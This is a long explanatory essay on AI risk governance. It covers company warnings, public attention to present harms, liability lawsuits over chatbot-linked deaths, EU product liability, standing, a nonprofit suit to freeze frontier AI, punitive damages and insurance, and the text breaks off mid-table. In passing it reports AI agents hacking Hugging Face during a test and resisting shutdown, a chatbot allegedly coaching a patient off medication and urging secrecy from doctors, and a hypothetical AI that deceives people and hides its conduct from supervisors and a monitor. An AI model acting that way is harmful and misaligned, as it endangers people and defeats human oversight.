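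AI's abilities grew fast in 2026. In his second lecture, Christiano cited a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours each. According to Infobae, AI systems completed about 40% of them acceptably by November, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than were made in the previous decade.

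Narayanan and Kapoor would not count either fact against their view of the economy. They wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it, just as a disappointing model should not make anyone more convinced. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI can test their view, and that evidence is less clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, but these companies are not typical employers. Financial Express cites an estimate by the bank ING that technology investment accounted for more than a third of US economic growth in the second quarter of 2026. That estimate measures spending, and a company can buy a lot of computing power before its customers change how they work.

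The intrusion into Hugging Face is a bigger problem for the argument about safety. It happened during a test, so AI can cause harm before it is deployed in the usual sense. Criminals can also use AI without waiting for staff training or a lawyer's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that ordinary security can prevent such attacks, since criminals have mostly used AI to exploit old kinds of weakness. But OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and still missed several warnings, which makes control look harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested.

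Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delays the use of AI, and therefore the harm, while Amodei thinks it delays the response to a technology that is moving much faster than institutions are.

Which of them is right depends on how many people have to adopt AI before it causes harm. Mass unemployment or a slow loss of human influence would require thousands of employers and public bodies to change how they work. These institutions change slowly, which would give society time to respond. But an engineered epidemic would require only one capable group, and an AI system could escape from a laboratory without having any customers. Slow institutions offer little protection against such events and may make recovery harder. The objection is therefore strong against predictions of rapid social transformation, but much weaker against the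 sudden disasters that most worry Christiano.

By November 2026 the two critics had changed their emphasis a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on how fast AI spreads and on the prospects of AI improving itself, a subject the original essay barely mentioned. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They now describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences, and they want society's ability to withstand and recover from harm to be central to that set.

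Their argument also applies to fewer laws than some opponents of regulation suppose. They oppose aggressive safety laws for a future superintelligence because rules written now would probably be badly targeted, according to a review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work. The reviewer adds that this objection does not apply to laws on the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

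### What the companies gain from warning

It is reasonable to suspect the companies' motives. The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) suggests they might want relief from a very expensive race, a comfortable cartel with regulators on its side, a way to avoid outside regulation, or recognition of their importance to national security. Warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) found it hard not to see the September statements as virtue signalling, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

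Some critics think the companies have shaped the whole debate. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the companies promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that the inventions' supposed danger is part of the myth. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who criticises how the news media decide who counts as an expert. Both think interviewers are in awe of people from the industry and treat outside critics as token sceptics. The Undark essay adds that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than dealing with the damage its products already do.

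Trump had a different suspicion, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would bankrupt them. If the rules would ruin these companies, a profit motive is a poor explanation for the warnings. The cartel theory doesn't have this problem, because a rule that the largest companies can afford can still keep smaller rivals out.

A company's profit motive affects how much its warning counts as evidence of danger. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If the company would issue a warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the observer's estimate should stay at 10% after hearing one. If it would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real but only 30% of the time when it was not, the estimate should rise to 25%. A strong profit motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence,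 but it gives the observer no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

The same applies to people who accuse campaigners of serving rich donors. Sacks has attacked what he calls a "doomer industrial complex" of well-funded safety groups. The fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious isn't an argument for it, but as one opponent of Sacks's theory told Fortune (2025), it also "isn't an argument against it".

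A warning deserves more weight when the person giving it has to give something up to do so. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said in a TPT broadcast that Coxon's statement had such an effect because he was leaving the industry and no longer had a stake in it. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Christiano's position is less simple because he helps to oversee OpenAI, though he does not work for it, and also leads a non-profit group that researches AI safety. Infobae cites the technology site Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps safety groups raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive.

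Evidence that does not depend on anyone's sincerity is better still. For example, Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute both reported incidents that involved other organisations' models. Outsiders can also partly check the reason Amodei has given for changing his mind. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models could not yet operate coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks.

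Much other evidence remains private. Christiano said that three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic examining internal data on the pace of AI research and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. Until such evidence is published, outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust, and the companies' critics have a legitimate complaint.

The motives matter most when companies propose remedies. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies and has promised this at Anthropic, which would make the company's claims easier to check. He also wants leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. The Business Times notes that competition authorities might not allow this, and such an agreement could protect the companies' profits as well as the public. The Irish Times columnist accepts that suspicion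 is natural but still supports a slowdown, pointing out that governments regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power despite the interests involved.

Distrust of AI companies can also be a reason to expect society-wide harm. The economist Kaushik Basu thinks AI agents could turn against their creators, but in *How to stop the AI apocalypse* he considers it more realistic that a handful of extremely rich people would use their control of powerful AI to end democracy. Someone who believes that AI companies manipulate public debate for their own ends should find this easier to imagine than most people do.

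### Attention to people whom AI already harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The strongest version of this objection is that parliaments have limited time for hearings and regulators have a limited number of inspectors, so any hour they spend on an AI takeover that may never happen is an hour they can't spend on biased hiring software or fake sexual images. Politicians may even prefer to focus on the remote danger, because doing so doesn't require any company to change its current products.

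Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to the public's attention. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in one newspaper style, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

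Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In the first experiment, people who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also rated it as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points, so the reading did not distract them from immediate harms.

In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, which could be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

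This is good evidence that alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms, at least in the short term. It is weak evidence about lawmakers, because people can become more concerned about two dangers at once, but committees have limited time for hearings. The participants also read only a few items, while politicians in September 2026 faced weeks of intense coverage and lobbying. To test the objection properly, researchers would have to compare how many hearings, staff and bills legislatures devoted to each kind of harm before and after such a period.

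Lind (2026) makes another version of the objection in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, arguing that existing laws, with some changes, are enough because AI is a tool with many separate uses. He claims the support of both Trump and Lina Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan did write that debates about new laws should not distract from the fact that existing ones already apply to AI. But in the post Lind quotes, she also wrote that governments "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside enforcement, so she gives little support to leaving the law largely as it is.

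The two writers in Breakthrough Journal make a similar complaint about the field of AI safety. They think fear of AI acting on its own has taken time away from the more obvious danger of people misusing it. This is plausible, though the two problems share some remedies. Stronger computer security, for instance, protects against both a criminal with an AI tool and an agent that escapes from a test.

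Price replies to the *Nature* editorial that society should deal with both present and future risks, partly because decisions made now limit the choices available later. That is sensible as a general aim, but a regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide which risks to prioritize. Rules that reduce both kinds of harm are easier to justify than those that help only if a particular prediction comes true.

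### Observations that would change the estimates

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens is a slow way to test the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance of disaster within three years, another gives 1%, and an observer initially finds them equally credible. After three years without a disaster, the observer should still think there is a 46% chance that the first forecast was the better one. Evidence about the steps that lead to a disaster can show more about which forecast is better, and can do so earlier.

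Several observations should make people more worried:

- AI agents keep operating outside a test environment after skilled staff have tried to shut them down. In the known incidents, people regained control.
- Products on public sale, with their normal safeguards switched on, do the kind of damage that test models did in 2026. The writers in Breakthrough Journal compare the known incidents to test flights, in which engineers deliberately push an aircraft to its limits. That comparison would fail if the same things happened to ordinary passengers.
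- Machine-learning research speeds up as suddenly as mathematics did in October. Christiano thinks this could happen, although experiments in machine learning are messier and need more computing power. In two months he raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds, while stressing that he had little confidence in the data.
- People without training, helped by a model, complete the difficult laboratory steps towards a dangerous pathogen in a controlled study.

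Other developments should make people less worried. More capable models might break rules less often, including in tests they cannot recognise as tests. AI might write nearly all the code at AI companies without making research much faster, because experiments, computing power or human decisions hold it back. Defenders might use AI to fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

Some forecasts can be checked by a specific date. In September 2026 Amodei said he was worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If independent testers find in September 2027 that the best agents are still far from able to do this, people should trust his next warning less. The lack of a takeover alone would not show that he was wrong, because he was describing what agents might be able to do, and companies may have improved their safeguards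 by then.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early-warning system that would detect when agents become able to transform particular kinds of work. They consider such abilities necessary but not always sufficient for large effects on society, so the system would have to track actual use as well. They acknowledged that if their view of AI is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

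## Lawsuits and insurance after harm has occurred

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, so they can avoid much of the dispute about forecasts. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, compensates the victim and gives companies a reason to take more care. It suits cases where an AI system injures one person, although judges are still deciding how older rules apply to chatbots. When the harm is society-wide, liability works poorly because nobody may have the right to sue, no company may be clearly to blame, or nobody may be able to pay.

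### From an injury to a payment

In January 2026 Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. Her parents allege that the chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, wrote a schedule for stopping it completely in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died around 12 February. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 27 October. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model is no longer available.

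The parents can clearly sue, because the law lets close relatives claim for a wrongful death. They then have to show that ChatGPT's advice caused it. The medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a test found that Wan's drug level was about a fifth of the minimum of the usual range. That is good evidence, but people who take their medicine as prescribed also sometimes die this way, so experts may disagree about whether Wan would have died without the advice. OpenAI may also blame the user. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that in an earlier case, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the company argued that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death.

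Judges consider the cause of each death separately, even within one family. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly fed his delusions. His estate and hers sued OpenAI separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let both cases continue, partly because the chatbot might have contributed to one death but not the other, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

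Wan's parents must also show that OpenAI was careless or that ChatGPT was defective, and they claim both. Negligence law makes a company liable if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict product liability makes it liable for a defective product however careful it was. The parents' lawyers base the defect claim on OpenAI's published rules for its models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that no user can override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, whereas the guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers say OpenAI therefore knew how to build a firm limit and could have built one for medicine. Courts are usually easier to persuade that a safer design was possible if the company already uses one elsewhere.

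OpenAI may argue that product liability doesn't apply, because in US law it traditionally covers products and not services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the company has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings. A case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, did not resolve whether chatbots are products. According to National Law Review, the judge's ruling treated the chatbot as a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question stayed open. The parties settled before the court decided whether the design was defective.

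If the family wins, OpenAI will have to pay damages, and the prospect of paying affects how much a company spends on protecting its other users. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent three deaths, each costing the company $5 million in damages. The safeguard saves $15 million, so it is worth buying. But if only one family in five sues and wins, the expected saving falls to $3 million, and a company that considers only its own costs will not buy it. Liability therefore deters harm only as far as victims can discover it, prove it and afford to sue.

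Courts can make suing cheaper by handling similar cases together. In February 2026, a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI so that the families' lawyers can share evidence and arguments. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. Courts can therefore address collective harm, at least when each victim has suffered a recognisable injury.

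It is hard to tell how much these cases have already deterred AI companies. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, months after other families had sued and months before Wan's parents did. The earlier lawsuits may have influenced that decision, but so may wider criticism that the model was too agreeable.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Some of these obstacles will be lower in the European Union. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so a company cannot avoid the directive by calling a chatbot a service. A claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

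The directive also makes those things easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company then has to disprove it. This could matter a great deal in AI cases, where the company holds all the evidence except the victim's record of a conversation.

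A company is not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless the national government has removed this defence. An AI developer might use the defence for a kind of behaviour that no existing test could have detected.

Only individual people can suffer the kinds of damage that the directive covers, although somebody else may bring a claim on their behalf.

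| Harm | Can a claimant recover under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to private property | Yes |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Yes |
| Damage to property used only for business | No |
| Purely financial loss | No |
| Discrimination or loss of privacy, with no other damage | No |
| Harm to elections or the rule of law | No |

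A European in Wan's position could use these rules. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used them against OpenAI, and a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring model could not use them either. Other laws may help in both cases. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims, including discrimination claims, easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

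### Harm without a claimant or a clear cause

To sue in a US federal court, a claimant needs "standing". The Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that she must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of her own that the defendant's conduct caused and a ruling can remedy. A citizen who complains only that AI has made elections less fair will usually fail the injury requirement, because every other citizen has the same complaint.

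A large number of victims does not bar such a case. If an AI system injured a million people, each would have standing to sue. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state sue over the federal government's failure to limit greenhouse gases. Although climate change affects everyone, the state had standing because rising seas were taking its own coastline.

People exposed to a risk that has not yet harmed them may also be unable to sue for damages. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The remaining 6,332 could not, because the false warnings had stayed in the company's files. The Court added that a person at risk may still ask for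 a court order preventing the harm if the risk is imminent and substantial.

People exposed to a dangerous AI model are in the same position as the 6,332 class members in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* who could not sue for damages in federal court over a risk of harm that had not materialized. To get a federal court order to prevent the harm, they would have to persuade a judge that a disaster is imminent, using forecasts that researchers dispute.

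Even people who have a right to sue may not use it. They may be unaware of the harm, find it too small to justify a case, or have agreed to the practice that caused it. Smuha calls these the knowledge gap, threshold and egocentrism problems. The threshold problem can leave very large losses uncompensated. If a chatbot's mistake costs ten million users $20 each, they lose $200 million in total, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover $20.

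A class action, in which one claimant sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, can largely solve the threshold problem when the loss is money. It is much less useful when the loss is public trust in elections or the courts, because there is no sum to share out.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil strongly supports liability but accepts that it can't address some harms. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he writes that a claim is unlikely to succeed if somebody uses AI to spread misinformation or interfere with an election. A claim is also unlikely to succeed when the chain of causes is long. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a model that Meta releases for anyone to download. If terrorists modify it and build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese companies learn from the model and start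 to catch up, OpenAI responds by taking less care, and one of OpenAI's systems then does harm. Meta's release contributed to that harm, but no court could reasonably make Meta pay for it.

Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to challenge in court. Thousands of employers and public bodies would each have made a lawful decision to delegate work to AI, and a claimant could not show that any single decision caused the harm.

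### A lawsuit on behalf of everyone

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups tried to bring a case about harm to everyone. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems on that date, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from running research into more capable AI. They argue in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, that California law lets them ask for this now, without waiting for mass casualties.

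The choice of court matters because federal standing rules do not bind California's courts. The groups rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private claimants to seek an order against an unlawful or unfair business practice if they have lost money or property because of it. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI.

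They probably hope to meet the requirement that way. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. A year later the US Supreme Court rejected such an argument from medical groups opposed to an abortion drug, holding that an organisation cannot give itself standing by spending money to oppose something. A state judge in San Francisco might therefore hear a complaint that a federal judge would dismiss.

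The groups also have to show that the companies are breaking the law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
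- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking fits existing law best, because breaking into computers is already a crime and the intrusion into Hugging Face is well documented. Developing very capable AI is not in itself a recognised offence, so the claims about future dangers need a broader legal basis. One such basis is public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety.

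Public nuisance is perhaps the closest traditional law comes to addressing society-wide harm. After nearly two decades of litigation over lead paint, three manufacturers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to ten California cities and counties. But public authorities brought that case over paint that was already in people's homes, whereas the non-profits are private claimants and most of the harm they fear has not happened.

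The freeze they want the judge to order is a bigger obstacle. Hetzscholdt thinks they have substantial evidence of control problems but will find it much harder to justify a freeze. In his view, they tend to assume that developers who do not fully understand a system cannot control it, although nobody can predict aircraft or medicines perfectly either. The judge would also need a way to decide whether each new model was "more capable" than the last, which is hard because a model can be better at chemistry and worse at following instructions.

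A resident of Hawaii sued to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company could show that it had proper safety measures. OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, not the courts, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. In 2023, another group of claimants asked for a temporary freeze because of "catastrophic risk to humanity". Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that they also accused OpenAI of taking their personal data. This gave them an individual injury to sue over, but one with little connection to the catastrophic risk.

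State governments are in a stronger position because they can enforce consumer law without having been injured themselves. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims, according to Bernard and Hendrix, though Iowa has a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. But Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states seek an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that these follow human values. Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

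A lawsuit can have some effect before a court rules. After Florida's request in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had added safeguards. The company was also under political pressure that month, so the request may not have been the main reason. Another lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny mentions, accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down.

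### Damages that no company could pay

Suppose a company worth $100 billion wants to release an AI system with a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm to society is $2 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $200 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the expected benefit to society would be four times the cost. If the disaster also stopped the courts from working, the company might not have to pay anything.

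Weil wants to solve this by making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. The money would take the form of punitive damages, which a court can award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky new drug and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this both from its human supervisors and from another AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. The calculation runs as follows:

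1. Each of 100 participants has suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The court finds that deploying such a deceptive system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion.
3. The expected harm from that risk is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
4. The court divides this among the participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

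The company pays $2.01 billion, about 200 times as much as compensation alone. Weil would combine this with strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it wasn't negligent. A company that only has to avoid negligence can stop once it has adopted the usual precautions, but nobody yet knows which precautions would make very capable AI safe. Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for better ones.

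American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which Weil accepts would be hard to prove in most AI cases. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, because punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone would not.

Legislatures cannot so easily change the limits set by the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much larger than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's are 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case, and nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would not be parties.

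Weil replies that some precedents support awards many times larger than the actual damages. In 1993, the Court upheld a $10 million award in a case with only $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a far larger loss. However, that loss would have fallen mainly on the same victim, and the Court's later decisions are stricter. This is probably the hardest objection for Weil's proposal to overcome in the United States.

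Another weakness is that punitive damages depend on an estimate of the risk and rise in direct proportion to it. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.02%, the damages should be $200 million, and if it is 2%, $20 billion. The superforecasters and AI experts who spent months discussing extinction still differed by a factor of eight. Weil answers that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if nobody states it. He adds that a jury would know more than a regulator deciding in advance, because it could examine how a particular system failed. That is a fair point about the kind of failure, but a jury sees only systems that have gone wrong, so it may overestimate the danger.

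Weil concedes that his method works poorly if near misses are unlikely. His example starts after the near miss, but a company deciding whether to release a system would also consider how likely a near miss was. If the chance is 10%, an award of $2 billion has an expected cost of only $200 million, no better than in the original problem. The award would have to be $20 billion to make the company face the whole risk. If the chance is 1%, it would have to be $200 billion, more than the company is worth. A company worth $100 billion can therefore face the full cost only if the chance of a near miss is at least 2%.

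Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one, as Weil acknowledges. The threat of damages would hardly affect some defendants. A foreign developer may have few assets in the country where it did the harm, and governments are often exempt from liability. Even when governments are liable, officials tend to respond more to political pressure than to financial loss.

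Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with developers who underestimate the danger. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the more cover its developer would need before deploying it. The developer would have to convince an insurer that the system was safe enough, or persuade investors to set aside the money. Either way, it would start paying for the risk long before any accident. But this depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover.

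### Why insurers are withdrawing

An insurer can promise far more money than it has because it expects only a few customers to claim at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and almost always receives fewer than 130. It can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve.

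If all 10,000 companies instead use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that it fails for all of them, the average cost is still $100 million a year. But the worst year now costs $10 billion, far more than the average, as with the all-or-nothing hazard in the imaginary region. The insurer would need about a century of premiums to pay for it, and the failure could come in the first year.

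Insurers normally buy insurance of their own from reinsurers, who spread their risk across unrelated disasters, such as hurricanes in one country and earthquakes in another. A popular AI model has users in many countries and industries, so if it fails, reinsurers may have no unaffected business to offset the losses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, warns that thousands of unrelated customers could suffer losses at the same time. Its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) compares this danger to terrorism and pandemics and finds that no insurer has yet put a credible price on it.

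Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Approval allows insurers to exclude AI but doesn't require them to. Most current policies date from before the spread of generative AI and don't mention it, so they generally still cover it, but customers may lose that coverage when they renew.

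The industry has a standard test of whether it can insure a risk, with nine criteria that the economist Baruch Berliner devised. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, applied it to generative AI in 2025. CSIS reports that AI failed three criteria outright:

- Maximum possible loss: nobody can put a credible upper limit on it.
- Frequency of losses: there is too little data to estimate it.
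- Information: customers know much more about their own use of AI than insurers do.

CSIS is inconsistent about the others, saying in one place that five are under strain and in another that all six are. It regards the lack of information as the most fundamental failure. Insurers cannot see which models a customer uses, or whether the safeguards the customer describes exist. The riskiest customers may therefore be the most eager to buy insurance, and customers may become less careful once they are insured.

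With better information, insurers could probably cover many ordinary risks, such as a shop's chatbot promising customers a discount that doesn't exist. Better information would help less with the largest possible loss. An insurer that knew which model each customer used could work out how much it would lose if the most popular one failed, but that wouldn't reduce the loss.

Some specialist insurers offer cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But the limits on such policies are only about $25–50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. The $1 trillion catastrophe in Weil's example would cost more than 3,000 times that amount.

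CSIS considers the retreat a loss for safety as well as for business, because insurers have often made dangerous activities safer. In 1896 American fire insurers founded the association that still writes the main fire codes, and car insurers have paid for crash research since 1959. Insurers that refuse all cover can't give customers a reason to meet safety conditions. The retreat is also a problem for the law Weil proposes. If no insurer will sell the cover it would require, only a developer with enormous reserves could deploy a powerful model, and the requirement would be close to a ban.

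To supply the missing data, CSIS proposes a public database of AI incidents modelled on an American aviation system that gives pilots who report mistakes confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Weil's plan could discourage companies from reporting to such a database, because a company that reported a near miss might owe $2 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of their incidents in 2026, but they might have disclosed much less if they had risked such an award.

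### Government as a backstop

The US Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, spreads the cost in two layers. The operator of a nuclear power station buys private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $158 million per reactor. Operators owe nothing beyond the combined total of about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide how to pay for the rest.

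CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages. It also points to the federal scheme that shares insured losses from terrorism. Private insurers could then cover ordinary AI failures without fearing that one catastrophe would bankrupt them. CSIS worries mainly that businesses will not adopt AI they cannot insure, and a backstop makes good sense as a way to address that. It would also compensate victims more reliably than a bankrupt company could.

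Weil objects that a limit on liability relieves developers of the losses that should worry them most. With a limit of $16 billion, a developer that created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would face an expected cost of $32 million, while the expected cost to society would be $2 billion. He thinks a limit was more defensible for nuclear power, because regulators knew how to make power stations safe and could require it. Nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee an AI system's safety no matter how capable it became, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

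The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on what would replace the limit. Under ordinary liability, the company worth $100 billion already ignores most of a $1 trillion loss, because its own expected cost is only $200 million. Abolishing a limit would achieve little without something like Weil's punitive damages or compulsory insurance.

Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes another solution. The state would act as the insurer of last resort, as in the Price-Anderson model, but AI developers would have to join and pay a fee that matched the risk they created. For a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $2 billion. The developer would owe it even without a near miss, and no victim would have to sue.

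The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including those who work for the developers. A scoring method would reward experts whose answers turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. Trout proposes spending the fees partly on safety research.

Trout's scheme would remove the need for a near miss, but it would rely more heavily on estimates of the risk, because Weil's jury would have a failed system to examine. The developers' own experts would have billions of dollars at stake in a low estimate, and the reward for honest answers might not outweigh that. No government could compensate its citizens for a disaster that destroyed the state itself, so for risks of that size, Trout's fee would work as a tax on dangerous development, which a company would pay before its system had harmed anyone.

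## Rules that apply before harm occurs

Trout's fee would make a company pay for a danger in advance, but the company could still decide what to do about it. Prior regulation goes further by making the company test its product, add a safeguard or wait for a licence before the product has hurt anyone.

### Four tests for choosing between lawsuits and rules

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell proposed four tests for deciding when a society should rely on liability and when it should regulate beforehand:

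- Knowledge: if a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability works well, because the company can choose the cheapest precaution that works. A less well-informed regulator may insist on the wrong one.
- Ability to pay: a company has little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for.
- Chance of escaping a lawsuit: victims may not know who harmed them, or may have lost too little to sue.
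- Running costs: a court deals only with the companies that have harmed somebody, while a regulator has to check all of them.

The last point can matter a lot when accidents are rare. Inspecting 1,000 factories at $20,000 each costs $20 million a year. If five have accidents and each court case costs $1 million, liability costs only $5 million. Shavell (2012) adds that because courts deal with so few companies, they can examine each one's conduct more closely than an inspector could.

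| Test | Car | Drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
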